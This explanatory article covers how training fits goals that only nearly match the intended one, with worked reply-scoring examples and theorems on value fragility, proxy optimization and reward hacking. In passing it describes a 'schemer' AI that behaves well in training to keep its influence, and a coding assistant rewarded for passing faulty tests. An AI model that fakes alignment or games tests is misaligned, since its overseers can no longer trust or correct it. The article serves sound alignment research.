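# Goals that nearly match the intended one and fit an AI system's training

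## Why training fits many goals besides the intended one

Developers build most current AI systems by machine learning rather than by writing rules for them to follow. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and run a training procedure that scores the network's outputs and adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The *intended goal* is what the developers want the finished system to pursue, such as giving accurate and courteous answers. But the procedure scores only the network's behaviour in the situations that training contains, and many other goals would have led to about the same behaviour there.

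A *near miss* is a goal that differs from the intended one but produces about the same behaviour in training. Near misses matter to AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, because a system can have one throughout training and show the difference only later, in a situation that nobody tried. Researchers disagree about how much of a problem this is, partly over facts and partly because people use the word "nearly" in at least four ways.

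### How training selects for behaviour

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. The system acts and receives a number called a *reward*, and training strengthens whatever inside the network contributed to the high-reward actions. The online essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a circuit that makes a system more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash brings high reward, training gives that circuit more influence. Training strengthens a circuit aimed at cleaning the room just as much as one aimed at getting the reward itself, as long as both lead to the same grabbing.

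The essay's second factor is "implicit priors", meaning everything other than selection by behaviour that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as how simply a network can represent them or how common they already were after earlier training on human text. Much of this is called *inductive bias*, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. When several goals fit the training, inductive bias and luck determine which one the system learns.

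Many goals can fit a system's training because training covers only some situations. The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system meets in training and how often it meets each. *Deployment* is the system's use afterwards, which has its own distribution. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain that two settings of a network's adjustable numbers can both do well on the training data and still differ elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on random effects such as the starting values. Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* only when the system stays capable in the new situation but pursues an unintended goal, not when it simply breaks down. The definition does not require anything like a desire inside the network. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if the system does well at the corresponding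 task, so the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

Many goals can fit an AI system's training even when the reward contains no mistakes. Mistakes make the problem worse. If a coding assistant's reward counts faulty test cases along with sound ones, the assistant will score higher by aiming to pass tests than by aiming to write correct code, so the intended goal is no longer even the best fit. The ambiguity that remains when every score is right is harder to remove.

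### One example and three near misses

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to value its replies by the formula

w × accuracy + pleasantness, with w = 3.

This goal gives weight to two *attributes*, accuracy and pleasantness. In training, graders score two replies from 0 to 10 on each attribute and mark which reply is better, applying the intended goal without error. The assistant ends up with some weight w of its own. The only constraint on w is that it must reproduce the graders' choices.

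If graders give accuracy three times the weight of a second quality, they prefer a reply that scores (6, 5), with accuracy listed first, to one that scores (5, 7), because 23 beats 22. A system that gives accuracy a weight of w agrees if 6w + 5 is more than 5w + 7, which means w is above 2. The graders also prefer (5, 9) to (6, 5), by 24 to 23, and the system agrees if w is below 4. Every weight between 2 and 4 therefore fits both comparisons. A system with any of these weights other than 3 has a *misweighted goal*, meaning that it values the right things in slightly wrong proportions.

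More comparisons narrow the range of weights that fit the training data, but they don't reduce it to the intended weight of 3. Each comparison sets a limit on w, the weight on accuracy, equal to the pleasantness one reply gains divided by the accuracy it gives up. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, there are 121 possible replies and 7,260 possible pairs. Writing each reply as (accuracy, pleasantness), the two limits closest to 3 come from preferring (6, 1) to (3, 9), which requires w above 8/3, and (3, 10) to (6, 0), which requires w below 10/3. Even if a grader compared every pair, any weight between about 2.67 and 3.33 would still fit. Scoring in tenths of a point narrows the range to roughly 2.97 to 3.03. A limit at exactly 3 would need two replies that the intended goal rates equally, and such a pair never produces a strict preference. A recorded tie between (6, 5) and (5, 8) would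 fix the weight at 3, but only if graders could tell an exact tie from a very close call.

This is a small instance of a general result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied methods that infer a reward function, the formula behind the scores, from demonstrations or comparisons. They found that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. Let f(R) be everything the data could reveal about a reward function R, and let g(R) be whatever the developer wants to compute from it, such as the best way to act. The paper shows that the ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions with the same f also have the same g. In the reply example, f is the ranking of training replies and g is the reply the assistant sends. Weights of 2.7 and 3.3 give the same f, and they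 lead to equally good choices as long as the replies available in deployment come from the same grid of whole-number scores. With other scores, the choices may not be equally good.

Even for very simple tasks, preference data can fit reward functions that favor different actions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs a decision problem in which two reward functions produce identical preferences across an exhaustive, noise-free set of comparisons but have different best first actions.

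Misweighting also occurs in trained systems. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a small grid world where it gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points themselves. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of them, so gathering shields made sense. A range of goals fits this training, from the intended one of preferring shields only while monsters are present to always preferring shields. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples, but it favored shields less than an agent that always preferred them would, so its goal fell between the two extremes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step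 episodes.

Now suppose that every reply in training had 100 words per point of accuracy. A goal that replaces accuracy with length, 3 × (words ÷ 100) + pleasantness, then reproduces every preference in the data. This is a *correlated proxy*, a near miss aimed at something that accompanied the intended goal in training. Game-playing agents have learned such proxies. In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level still ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere. The 7,260 extra comparisons that narrowed the range for w cannot rule out the length goal, because length and accuracy move together in each. Only a *distinguishing situation*, where the intended goal and the near miss lead to different actions, can separate the two. An example is a choice between a padded wrong answer and a short correct one.

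A few distinguishing situations in training may not be enough to rule out a proxy either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise condition for this in terms of *regret*, which is how much worse a choice is, judged by the intended goal, than the best available choice. (An assistant that sends the (5, 7) reply when (6, 5) was available has a regret of 1.) In the paper's running example, a mouse should look for cheese in a maze, but the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy. Let α be the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals, and let ε be the highest average regret at which training still counts a system as good enough. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, then at least one good-enough system pursues the proxy perfectly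 in deployment. In training, such a system has no regret in the ordinary situations and a regret of at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average regret is at most α.

If 1% of training situations are distinguishing and training tolerates a 2% shortfall, a corner-seeking mouse passes. If 90% of deployment situations are distinguishing, and the mouse can lose more than half the attainable value in each by chasing the corner, it can lose more than 45% on average. The theorem shows that such a system exists among the systems training would accept, but not how likely training is to produce it, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive bias out of the model.

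The remaining kind of near miss is a *goal that diverges only at extremes*, which matches the intended goal across the whole range that training covered but differs outside it. Suppose a goal is identical to the intended one up to a pleasantness score of 10, but gives each point above 10 ten times the weight. No training reply scored above 10, so no comparison between replies could distinguish the two goals. If the assistant later becomes able to write replies more flattering than any its graders saw, this goal will favour those replies almost regardless of their accuracy.

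The table gives the score of each reply in a pair under the intended goal and under one near miss of each kind. Each reply has 100 words per point of accuracy unless stated otherwise.

| Choice between | Intended goal (w = 3) | Misweighted goal (w = 2.5) | Length in place of accuracy | Tenfold pleasantness above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) and (5, 7) | 23 to 22 | 20 to 19.5 | 23 to 22 | 23 to 22 |
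| (5, 9) and (6, 5) | 24 to 23 | 21.5 to 20 | 24 to 23 | 24 to 23 |
| (6, 1) and (3, 9) | 19 to 18 | **16 to 16.5** | 19 to 18 | 19 to 18 |
| (9, 5) in 200 words and (2, 5) in 900 words | 32 to 11 | 27.5 to 10 | **11 to 32** | 32 to 11 |
| (10, 10) and (1, 14) | 40 to 17 | 35 to 16.5 | 40 to 17 | **40 to 53** |

All four goals agree on the top two rows, which are the original training data. Each near miss differs from the intended goal in exactly one of the other rows (in bold), and that row is different for each. A developer who thought only of finer comparisons would catch the near miss with the wrong weight but not the other two.

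### Ruling out rivals

The obvious remedy is to rule out the near misses. Supporting a hypothesis by ruling out its rivals is called *eliminative induction* in the philosophy of science. Norton (1994) describes the form of such an argument in *Science and Certainty*. Some premises define a universe of possibilities, others eliminate members of that universe, and the conclusion is whatever remains. He compares it to a detective with a list of suspects. Ruling out rivals supports a theory more than fit alone does, since any number of rivals may fit the evidence equally well. The method moves the risk of error into the premise that defines the universe of possibilities, where people can examine it. Norton does not claim that it removes the risk.

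Training can't rule out the unintended goals one at a time, because the weights between 2 and 4 form a continuum. A test that excludes exactly 2.9 leaves 2.91, 2.95 and infinitely many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* handles a continuous range of hypotheses in the standard way, by assigning probability to regions of it rather than to single points. Suppose every weight from 0 to 10 was equally plausible before training. The probability that the assistant's weight is within 0.1 of the intended 3 is 10% after the two training comparisons and 30% after all 7,260 comparisons. The probability that the weight is exactly 3 is zero in both cases, so if safety required the exact goal, no amount of this evidence would help.

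Elimination can still work on infinitely many rivals if each step rules out many of them at once. Each comparison in the example does this, since one preference eliminates every weight on the wrong side of a cut. Norton gives a larger example from physics. In 1911 and 1912, Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré asked whether any theory with continuous energy levels could explain the heat radiation from a perfectly black body. They assumed little more than that the radiation consists of very many parts exchanging energy in equilibrium. From this and the observation that the total energy is finite, they derived that the energy levels must contain a jump. This ruled out every continuous theory that met the assumption, including those nobody had written down.

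*The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a philosophy talk, describes the familiar worry that elimination only shifts the problem to listing the alternatives, and notes that alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen have undone influential arguments of this type. The same can happen with trained systems. The set of possible weights did not include the length proxy, so a developer could narrow w to a tiny range without ruling the proxy out. Some rivals also cannot be ruled out by any evidence gathered beforehand. A goal that matches the intended one until 2040 and reverses it afterwards passes every test that anyone can run today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easy to invent a hypothesis that accounts for all the evidence, and that only its prior implausibility counts against it. For AI systems, inductive bias takes the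 place of prior plausibility. Whether it deserves the confidence that scientists have in their judgments about which hypotheses are absurd is an open question.

### Four meanings of "near"

Whether surviving near misses are dangerous depends on what they are near to, and in what respect. (Doubling every score in a goal changes none of the choices it recommends, so comparing two goals by their scores first requires putting them on a common scale.)

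A goal is *near everywhere* if its score differs from the intended score by at most a small amount in every situation the system could bring about, including situations far from anything in training. If accuracy ranges from 0 to 10, a weight of 2.9 meets this standard, because the score it gives any reply is within 1 point of the intended score, out of a maximum of 40. If accuracy had no upper limit, the gap could grow indefinitely and the same weight would fail.

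Being *near on average over a sample* is a much weaker condition. Imagine 1,000 replies, of which 999 have a length that matches their accuracy and one is the padded wrong answer from the table. The length goal overrates that one reply by 21 points, so its average error across the sample is only 0.021, which would look very good to a developer. But a system that searches many possible replies for the highest-scoring one, rather than drawing at random from the sample, may go straight to the padded one. How far the average can mislead depends on *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely a system searches for outcomes that score highest on its goal.

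A goal can also be *near in ingredients*, meaning that it has all, or all but one, of the intended goal's attributes, in somewhat different proportions or combined in a slightly different way. People often mean this when they call a system's values "almost right". Nearness in ingredients guarantees little by itself. The goal that counts each point of pleasantness above 10 tenfold contains only accuracy and pleasantness, yet its score for the (1, 14) reply is off by 36 points.

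Finally, a goal is *near in training behaviour* if it would have led to about the same actions in training. All near misses are near in this sense by definition, and some are near only in this sense. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an AI, which it calls a *schemer*, that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run and understands that it must first get through training with its influence intact. The schemer's goal has nothing in common with the intended one, but it gives the AI reason to behave in training just as the reward favours. In the essay's simplest model, schemers fit training as well as any system can, and so do systems that seek reward for its own sake and systems with a patchwork of narrow motives that happen to add up to high reward. The essay also gives reasons why schemers might fit less well. For example, a schemer may misjudge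 when it is safe to act and give itself away.

A goal that is near the intended one everywhere is also near it on average over any sample. Hardly any other inference between the four kinds of nearness is safe. The least safe is the one developers would most like to make, that a goal is near the intended one everywhere because the system behaves almost as intended in training. Testing measures behaviour directly but provides very little evidence about the other three kinds.

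### The question and five answers

Developers may need to rule out, one by one or in groups, the goals that nearly match the intended one before they can rely on a system. Or they may be able to tolerate some of these goals, or contain the harm that any of them could do.

The people most worried think any nearly right goal may be disastrous because of *value fragility*, the claim that slightly different goals lead to very different outcomes when pursued to the extreme. Their most direct opponents think most nearly right goals are safe enough, since a system that is slightly wrong about what matters will usually choose outcomes that are only slightly worse. Others trust training itself, because its inductive biases may steer systems away from harmful variants of the intended goal without anyone having to identify them. Some researchers accept that the harmful variants are a real possibility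 but expect to rule them out in groups, with tests or arguments that each remove a whole class of goals. Others would leave the variants in place and limit the harm by restricting what a system can do or how hard it pursues its goal.

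## The view that any nearly right goal may be disastrous

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, named value fragility in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He was answering people who expected a future full of alien minds with alien aims to be worthwhile in its own way. He agreed that it could be if those minds inherited enough of what humans care about, but thought it would otherwise very probably be dull and pointless.

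Yudkowsky's examples each start from a nearly complete set of human values and leave out one item. A mind without boredom finds the best experience and replays it forever. A mind that values the feelings of discovery and love, but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them, gives itself those feelings without discovering anything. A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he said he didn't know whether this case was possible.

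Yudkowsky argued that a very intelligent system would not necessarily notice and repair a gap in its values, because the values humans would use to recognize the gap exist in human brains and not in every possible mind. A system that lacks boredom, for example, has nothing that would make it want boredom. He also rejected the idea that any successful mind must end up disliking repetition. He argued that most goal-maximizing systems would explore only as much as was efficient, then spend nearly all their time on the best option they had found.

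Yudkowsky claimed less in the essay than people often take from it. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value," only that more than one possible blow would. He also said the conclusion rested on a long series of earlier posts, which he did not try to summarize. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose individual loss would destroy most of the future's potential value. But he added that humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only those three. If those three are enough for friendship with aliens, a goal could be wrong about many other things without ruining the future.

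### Why a small error might matter so much

Yudkowsky's boredom example removes a value entirely. The philosopher Carlsmith, in the essay *An even deeper atheism*, credits the researcher Katja Grace with the point that all of Yudkowsky's examples do this, but notes that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that, given an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI creates falls rapidly as the description mutates. That claim would cover wrong proportions and slightly wrong concepts as well as missing ones.

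The best general argument Carlsmith could find for the broader claim is a version of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The intended goal and a slightly wrong one mostly rank the options that a system ordinarily considers in similar ways, but this stops being true across the far larger set of options that a far more powerful system searches. Ranking highest by the slightly wrong goal is then no evidence of an outcome's value by the intended goal, so we should expect that outcome to be about as good as one picked at random, and nearly every random arrangement of matter is worthless to humans.

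The argument depends on the agreement between the two goals breaking down, and Carlsmith notes that it needs a much fuller account of when and why this happens. Sometimes the goals continue to agree. In the earlier example, if both scores are capped at 10 and the assistant can write a reply that scores (10, 10), that reply is its favourite whether its weight on accuracy is 3 or 2.9, however hard it searches.

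Carlsmith mainly applies the argument to people. Humans also differ slightly in what they value, and some of his friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or with pleasant experiences inside a machine. If any small difference is ruinous under extreme optimization, then most people would find each other's ideal futures nearly worthless, and a person who reads a moving book may become a danger to the person they were the day before. Hardly anyone believes this, but a defender of value fragility who rejects it has to explain why small differences in values would be ruinous between people and AI systems but not between people. One candidate is that humans would agree if they thought about their values for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

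That candidate raises the separate question of whether two slightly different minds would settle on different goals after reflection. Value fragility concerns goals that are already settled and slightly different. Reflection might remove small differences in temperament, even if any difference that survived would be ruinous. Or it might leave everyone a little different in ways that do almost no harm. A developer who worries about an AI system with slightly wrong dispositions needs to know both whether the system would move toward the intended goal as it reflected and how much any remaining gap would matter.

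Whether a nearly right goal leads to disaster also depends on how hard the system optimizes for it. The standard paperclip example understates how much optimization is needed, because paperclips are so far from human values that even a halfhearted paperclip maker produces very little that humans want. An assistant that tries to be honest but has a slightly odd idea of honesty will act much like an honest one in ordinary work, and would differ only if it searched through strange options. Some goals can also be fully met. A system that wants at least one paperclip can make one and leave the rest of the world alone. The argument is strongest for a system that always wants more and has no limit on how far ahead it plans or how many resources it can use. It is a further assumption that capable AI systems will be like that.

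### A goal with one attribute missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, gives a mathematical counterpart to Yudkowsky's examples. They describe the world by a list of attributes, each with a floor below which it can't fall. The intended goal gives weight to every attribute, but the system's goal leaves some out. A cost function, which rises with every attribute, limits which combinations are possible. Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a state that is best by its own goal, every attribute missing from that goal ends up at its floor.

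To prove this, suppose the system has settled on a state where some attribute missing from its goal is still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources without making the state any worse by the system's goal. The system could use those resources to raise an attribute its goal does include, so the state it settled on was not the best by that goal. An academic department that pursued only its publication count would cut originality in the same way, because the time it takes to make a paper original could go into another paper.

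*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives a small example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, both at least 0. The intended goal is to maximize x + y, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximizes only happiness reaches x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), with a total of 6, the system has made it worse. If it started at (2, 2), with a total of 4, the system has made it slightly better, even though it has eliminated beauty.

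Driving an attribute to its floor is therefore not always a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which it is. The condition is that, for every level of intended value, the states that resources allow and that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set if one ignores the floors. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every incomplete goal and every level of value, however low, the goal omits some attribute for which a low enough floor makes the intended value eventually fall to that level or below and stay there.

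Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the floors really are. The happiness example meets the condition, yet the system still improves on (2, 2). It is too strong because it excludes every intended goal that has a lower limit on how bad things can get, and an incomplete goal can obviously do harm even when there is such a limit. Neth proposes replacing it with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some missing attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the present one. Under that condition, the first theorem guarantees that a system makes things worse if it settles on the state its goal ranks highest. The condition seems plausible for the attributes people care about most. For example, few departments would think that any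 number of worthless papers made up for having no good ones.

The result describes only where the system ends up. It does not show how soon things start to go wrong, as Neth acknowledges, and a great deal of useful optimization might come first.

Neth also asks which near misses the model covers. It directly covers goals that leave something out. It can also cover a correlated proxy, since the first theorem does not require the intended goal to include what the system values. If people want only x and the system values only y, the system will reduce x to its minimum whenever the two compete for the same budget, however closely they moved together beforehand. An assistant that values only length, for example, would minimize accuracy if both took effort. The model does not cover a goal that includes every attribute but combines them wrongly, such as by using an unweighted sum instead of a weighted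 one.

### All the right attributes in the wrong proportions

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take up that remaining case and two others in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train an agent, use a fixed test to check that its goal is close to the human one, and then release it to reshape the world. The human goal f and the agent's goal g each assign a number to every possible state of the world, and g is called a proxy for f if it passes the test. The question is whether any goal that passes could still be disastrous.

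To answer it, they need a definition of optimization that doesn't depend on how an agent works. They define an *optimizer* as a function that takes a goal g, an initial probability for every state of the world and a number k for its power, and returns new probabilities. When k = 0, the probabilities don't change. Raising k never lowers the expected value of g. As k grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches the highest available value, so the probability concentrates on states whose g-value is close to it. For example, an optimizer can multiply the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

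A goal g is *η-catastrophic* for f if, for every optimizer and every set of initial probabilities, the expected human value falls to η or below in the limit of unlimited power. If η is the lowest possible human value, g is *catastrophic*. This definition is demanding because it excludes goals that lead to ruin under some optimizers but to a good outcome under others.

Now suppose the test guarantees that the agent values every attribute humans value and always prefers more of each, so that its goal can be wrong only in how it trades attributes off against one another. If the set of possible states is bounded, a system that maximizes such a goal always ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. The theorem is that an η-catastrophic goal of this type exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a human value of η or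 less. For any point on the frontier, including the one humans like least, one can construct a goal that values every attribute humans value and prefers that point to all others.

The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheap ingredients allow more meals and better ingredients please more customers, so the frontier is a curve that trades meals against satisfaction. At one end of the curve, the number of meals is as high as possible and satisfaction is zero. A goal can increase with both attributes and still be highest at that end.

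In a simple example, an agent whose goal is slightly wrong does almost as well for the owner as one whose goal is right. Suppose that meals and satisfaction each run from 0 to 10, that the restaurant can reach any combination whose squares add up to at most 100, and that the owner values the two equally. The owner's favourite point is about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.14. An agent that gives meals 20% too much weight picks about 7.7 and 6.4, which the owner rates at 14.08. Giving meals three times the proper weight lowers the owner's total by about a tenth. Only an agent that hardly cares about satisfaction would pick the far end of the curve, which the owner rates at 10. The theorem applies equally to agents whose proportions are slightly off and agents whose proportions are wildly wrong, because the test it analyses checks only that the ingredients are present.

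Whether a goal with the right attributes can lead to the very worst state also depends on which states are possible. It can do so only if some state is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other. In the restaurant, the all-meals point can't be the worst, since serving fewer meals to equally unhappy customers would be worse. But the possible states of two attributes a and b might instead fill a diamond with corners at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4). Humans who value 2a + b rate (10, 0) highest, at 20, and (0, 10) lowest, at 10. An agent that values a + 2b rates (0, 10) highest, so it would choose the state that humans rate lowest. An agent that values a + b would choose (6, 6), which humans rate at 18. Cross and colleagues describe regions with such corners as possible but not very natural, and they think the same of regions where no goal of this type can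 do any harm.

### A goal that is wrong about a few situations

The paper's other two results concern goals that match the intended one almost everywhere. The test for these goals limits how often they disagree with the intended one, so they are near it on average over a sample but not necessarily everywhere.

In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and values run from 0 to 1. Under the test, the agent's goal may differ from the human one in at most a share β of the states. The example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans like it best if both trains go straight, less if one turns, and least if both turn, because the trains would then crash.

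| Setting of the switches | Human value | Value to the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two goals agree on three states out of four, so the near miss passes any test with β of at least 1/4. If all four settings start equally likely and we apply the example optimizer above, the expected human value changes with optimizing power as follows.

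| Power k | Optimizing for the human goal | Optimizing for the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

At low power, the agent with the wrong goal does almost no damage. At high power it nearly always causes the crash.

In general, if humans rate no state as perfect (exactly 1) and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic goal passes the test whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states. If β is smaller, the test allows no disagreement at all, so only the human goal itself can pass. Each extra switch doubles the number of states, so the threshold shrinks quickly. A railway with ten switches has 1,024 states, and one with twenty has more than a million.

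The result is less bleak if humans regard some states as perfect. If their values take at least three levels, a catastrophic goal exists only if β is at least (number of perfect states + 1) / (total number of states). A catastrophic goal must misrate every perfect state, because an agent that rated one correctly would rate it at least as highly as any other state and might end up there. The goal must also overrate a bad state. With 100 perfect settings out of 1,024, a test that tolerated 9% disagreement would rule out every catastrophic goal.

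This reassurance depends heavily on the demanding definition of a catastrophic goal. If humans and the agent both rated the straight-through setting at 1, but the agent also rated the crash at 1, the agent would be indifferent between the best outcome and the worst. The definition would not classify this goal as catastrophic, even though some optimizers would cause the crash every time and others half the time.

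Counting disagreements is also a crude measure of closeness. A goal that was off by 0.001 in every state would fail almost any such test yet be nearly harmless. For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues therefore add a tolerance. The state of the world is now a point in an n-dimensional box, and both goals are continuous and take the values 0 and 1 somewhere. A goal passes the test if, for a state drawn from some sampling distribution, the chance that it differs from the human goal by more than α is below β. The theorem shows that for any human goal and any α and β strictly between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic goal passes.

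The proof constructs a nearly right but disastrous goal from the human goal f and a state b that humans rate at 0. It trims the top and bottom of f by at most half the tolerance, so that no state has a value of 1, then adds a narrow spike that rises to exactly 1 at b. A second spike, going down to 0 at another state, keeps the goal in the required form. Both spikes are so narrow that the chance of sampling a state inside either one is below β. Outside the spikes, the two goals differ by less than the tolerance, so the new goal counts as nearly right. But its single best state is b, so more optimizing power moves the agent closer to the state humans like least.

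Suppose the world is a line from 0 to 1, each point's value to humans is its position on the line, and the test uses uniform sampling with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01. A second goal can be made by trimming these values to between 0.025 and 0.975, adding a spike of width 0.003 at the point 0, and adding a dip that extends 0.003 to either side of the midpoint. This goal stays within 0.025 of the human goal over 99.1% of the line, but its best point is 0, the worst point for humans.

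In worlds with many dimensions, the spike doesn't have to be narrow to occupy very little of the space. In ten dimensions, far fewer than real situations have, a ball whose radius is a tenth of the width of the box occupies less than a billionth of its volume. Researchers who sampled a million states uniformly at random would have at most about one chance in 2,000 of landing in either of two such balls.

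A spike that is hard for testers to find by chance may also be hard for the agent to find, but in this model the extra difficulty doesn't protect people for long. With the four railway settings, the crash becomes more likely than not at a k of about 4.3. With twenty switches and a single crash setting that the agent rates at 1, while it rates every other setting at 0.9 or less, a k of 139 is always enough to make the crash more likely than not. The second case has about 260,000 times as many settings as the first but requires at most 32 times the power. It is unclear how k corresponds to the abilities of any real system, and an agent that improves its plans in small steps might never find the spike.

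Testing the worst state directly helps only a little. If humans regard exactly one state as the worst and the researchers always check that state, no fully catastrophic goal can pass. Goals that reduce human value to any level above the minimum can still pass, because the spike can move to a neighbouring state. A test that limited the gap in every state would exclude the worst goals, as the next section explains, but researchers would need to know the agent's values in situations they never sampled.

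### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

In the railway example, an agent with a completely random goal would be equally likely to favour each of the four settings, so the average human value of its favourite would be 0.5. The agent that was right about three of the four settings ends at 0, a worse outcome even though its goal is closer to the intended one.

Some people who give priority to preventing suffering fear that a nearly right goal could cause suffering on a vast scale. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to create minds. A system whose goal is to benefit minds, but whose concept of what is good for them is slightly wrong, might create enormous numbers of them. For example, if people asked an AI to fill the universe with happy beings and its concept of happiness was a little off, the result could be a vast population with something like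 severe depression. A worse possibility is a system that represents human values perfectly but with the sign reversed. It would seek out whatever humans most want to avoid, and a better understanding of human values would make the outcome worse.

Reversals like this happen in ordinary life. In 2016, a fraudulent email asked John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, to change his password. An aide checked with the campaign's IT staff, and one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account. Gibberish would have done less harm than this reply, which was missing only two letters.

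On this view, the risk from near misses rises and then falls as alignment improves. It is close to zero when developers make no attempt to give a system human values or succeed completely, and it peaks somewhere in between. This risk could matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI system a concern about suffering could remove at most that millionth, while reversing the sign of that concern could produce all the suffering that is possible. Even a chance of reversal slightly above one in a million would then outweigh the benefit. A reversal matters much less to someone who mainly wants to create happiness, because the future has little happiness to lose by default and much to gain.

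The numbers in this calculation are invented, and the conclusion is uncertain even for people who share the priority. A system with slightly wrong ideas about happiness might still know enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony, while a paperclip maker would have no reason to avoid them if simulating suffering creatures helped it make paperclips. A nearly right system might also be mistaken about which things are conscious, which could lead to fewer conscious beings. Still, the argument gives a reason not to assume that every step toward the intended goal makes a system safer.

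### Why almost any two goals conflict somewhere

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) shows that it is usually impossible to simplify a goal, for example by leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions, so that the result can never work against the intended goal. The paper compares two reward functions across a set of *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions. The pair is *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected total of one reward while lowering that of the other, and *unhackable* otherwise.

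Across all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them rates every policy the same or the two rank all policies identically. The expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. Each reward function therefore has a single direction in which a change of behaviour raises it fastest. If these directions differ even slightly between two reward functions, some change of behaviour raises the expected total of one and lowers that of the other.

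Two goals for an AI assistant may both value accuracy and pleasantness in its replies but give accuracy slightly different weights. If both give pleasantness a weight of 1, while one gives accuracy a weight of 3 and the other 2.5, they disagree about whether a small change to a reply is an improvement in about 2% of the possible directions of change. With accuracy weights of 3 and 2.9, they disagree in about 0.3%. The disagreement disappears only when the weights are equal.

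Unhackable pairs exist when the system has only a finite number of policies to choose from. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected statement of this result, which requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on a single line. The 121 replies with whole-number scores are an example, since lowering the weight from 3 to 2.9 breaks some ties but reverses no choices.

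The conflict returns if the options include gambles between replies. For example, one option could be sure to send (6, 5), while another has a 95% chance of sending (5, 8) and a 5% chance of sending (5, 7). The sure option scores higher with a weight of 3, by 23 to 22.95, but the gamble scores higher with a weight of 2.9, by 22.45 to 22.4.

The intended goal loses only a twentieth of a point in that case, which is not a disaster. Two goals count as hackable if they rank even two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that Skalse and colleagues regarded this definition as particularly strict. Their theorem rules out the hope that a simplified goal will never conflict with the intended one, but it leaves open how much harm a conflict does. It therefore supports the view that near misses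 are disastrous much less than it may seem to.

### Existence and likelihood

The main objection is that the theorems show that disastrous near misses exist but don't show that training produces them. Cross and colleagues themselves describe the goal with the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, someone would have to specify how likely training is to produce each goal that passes the test.

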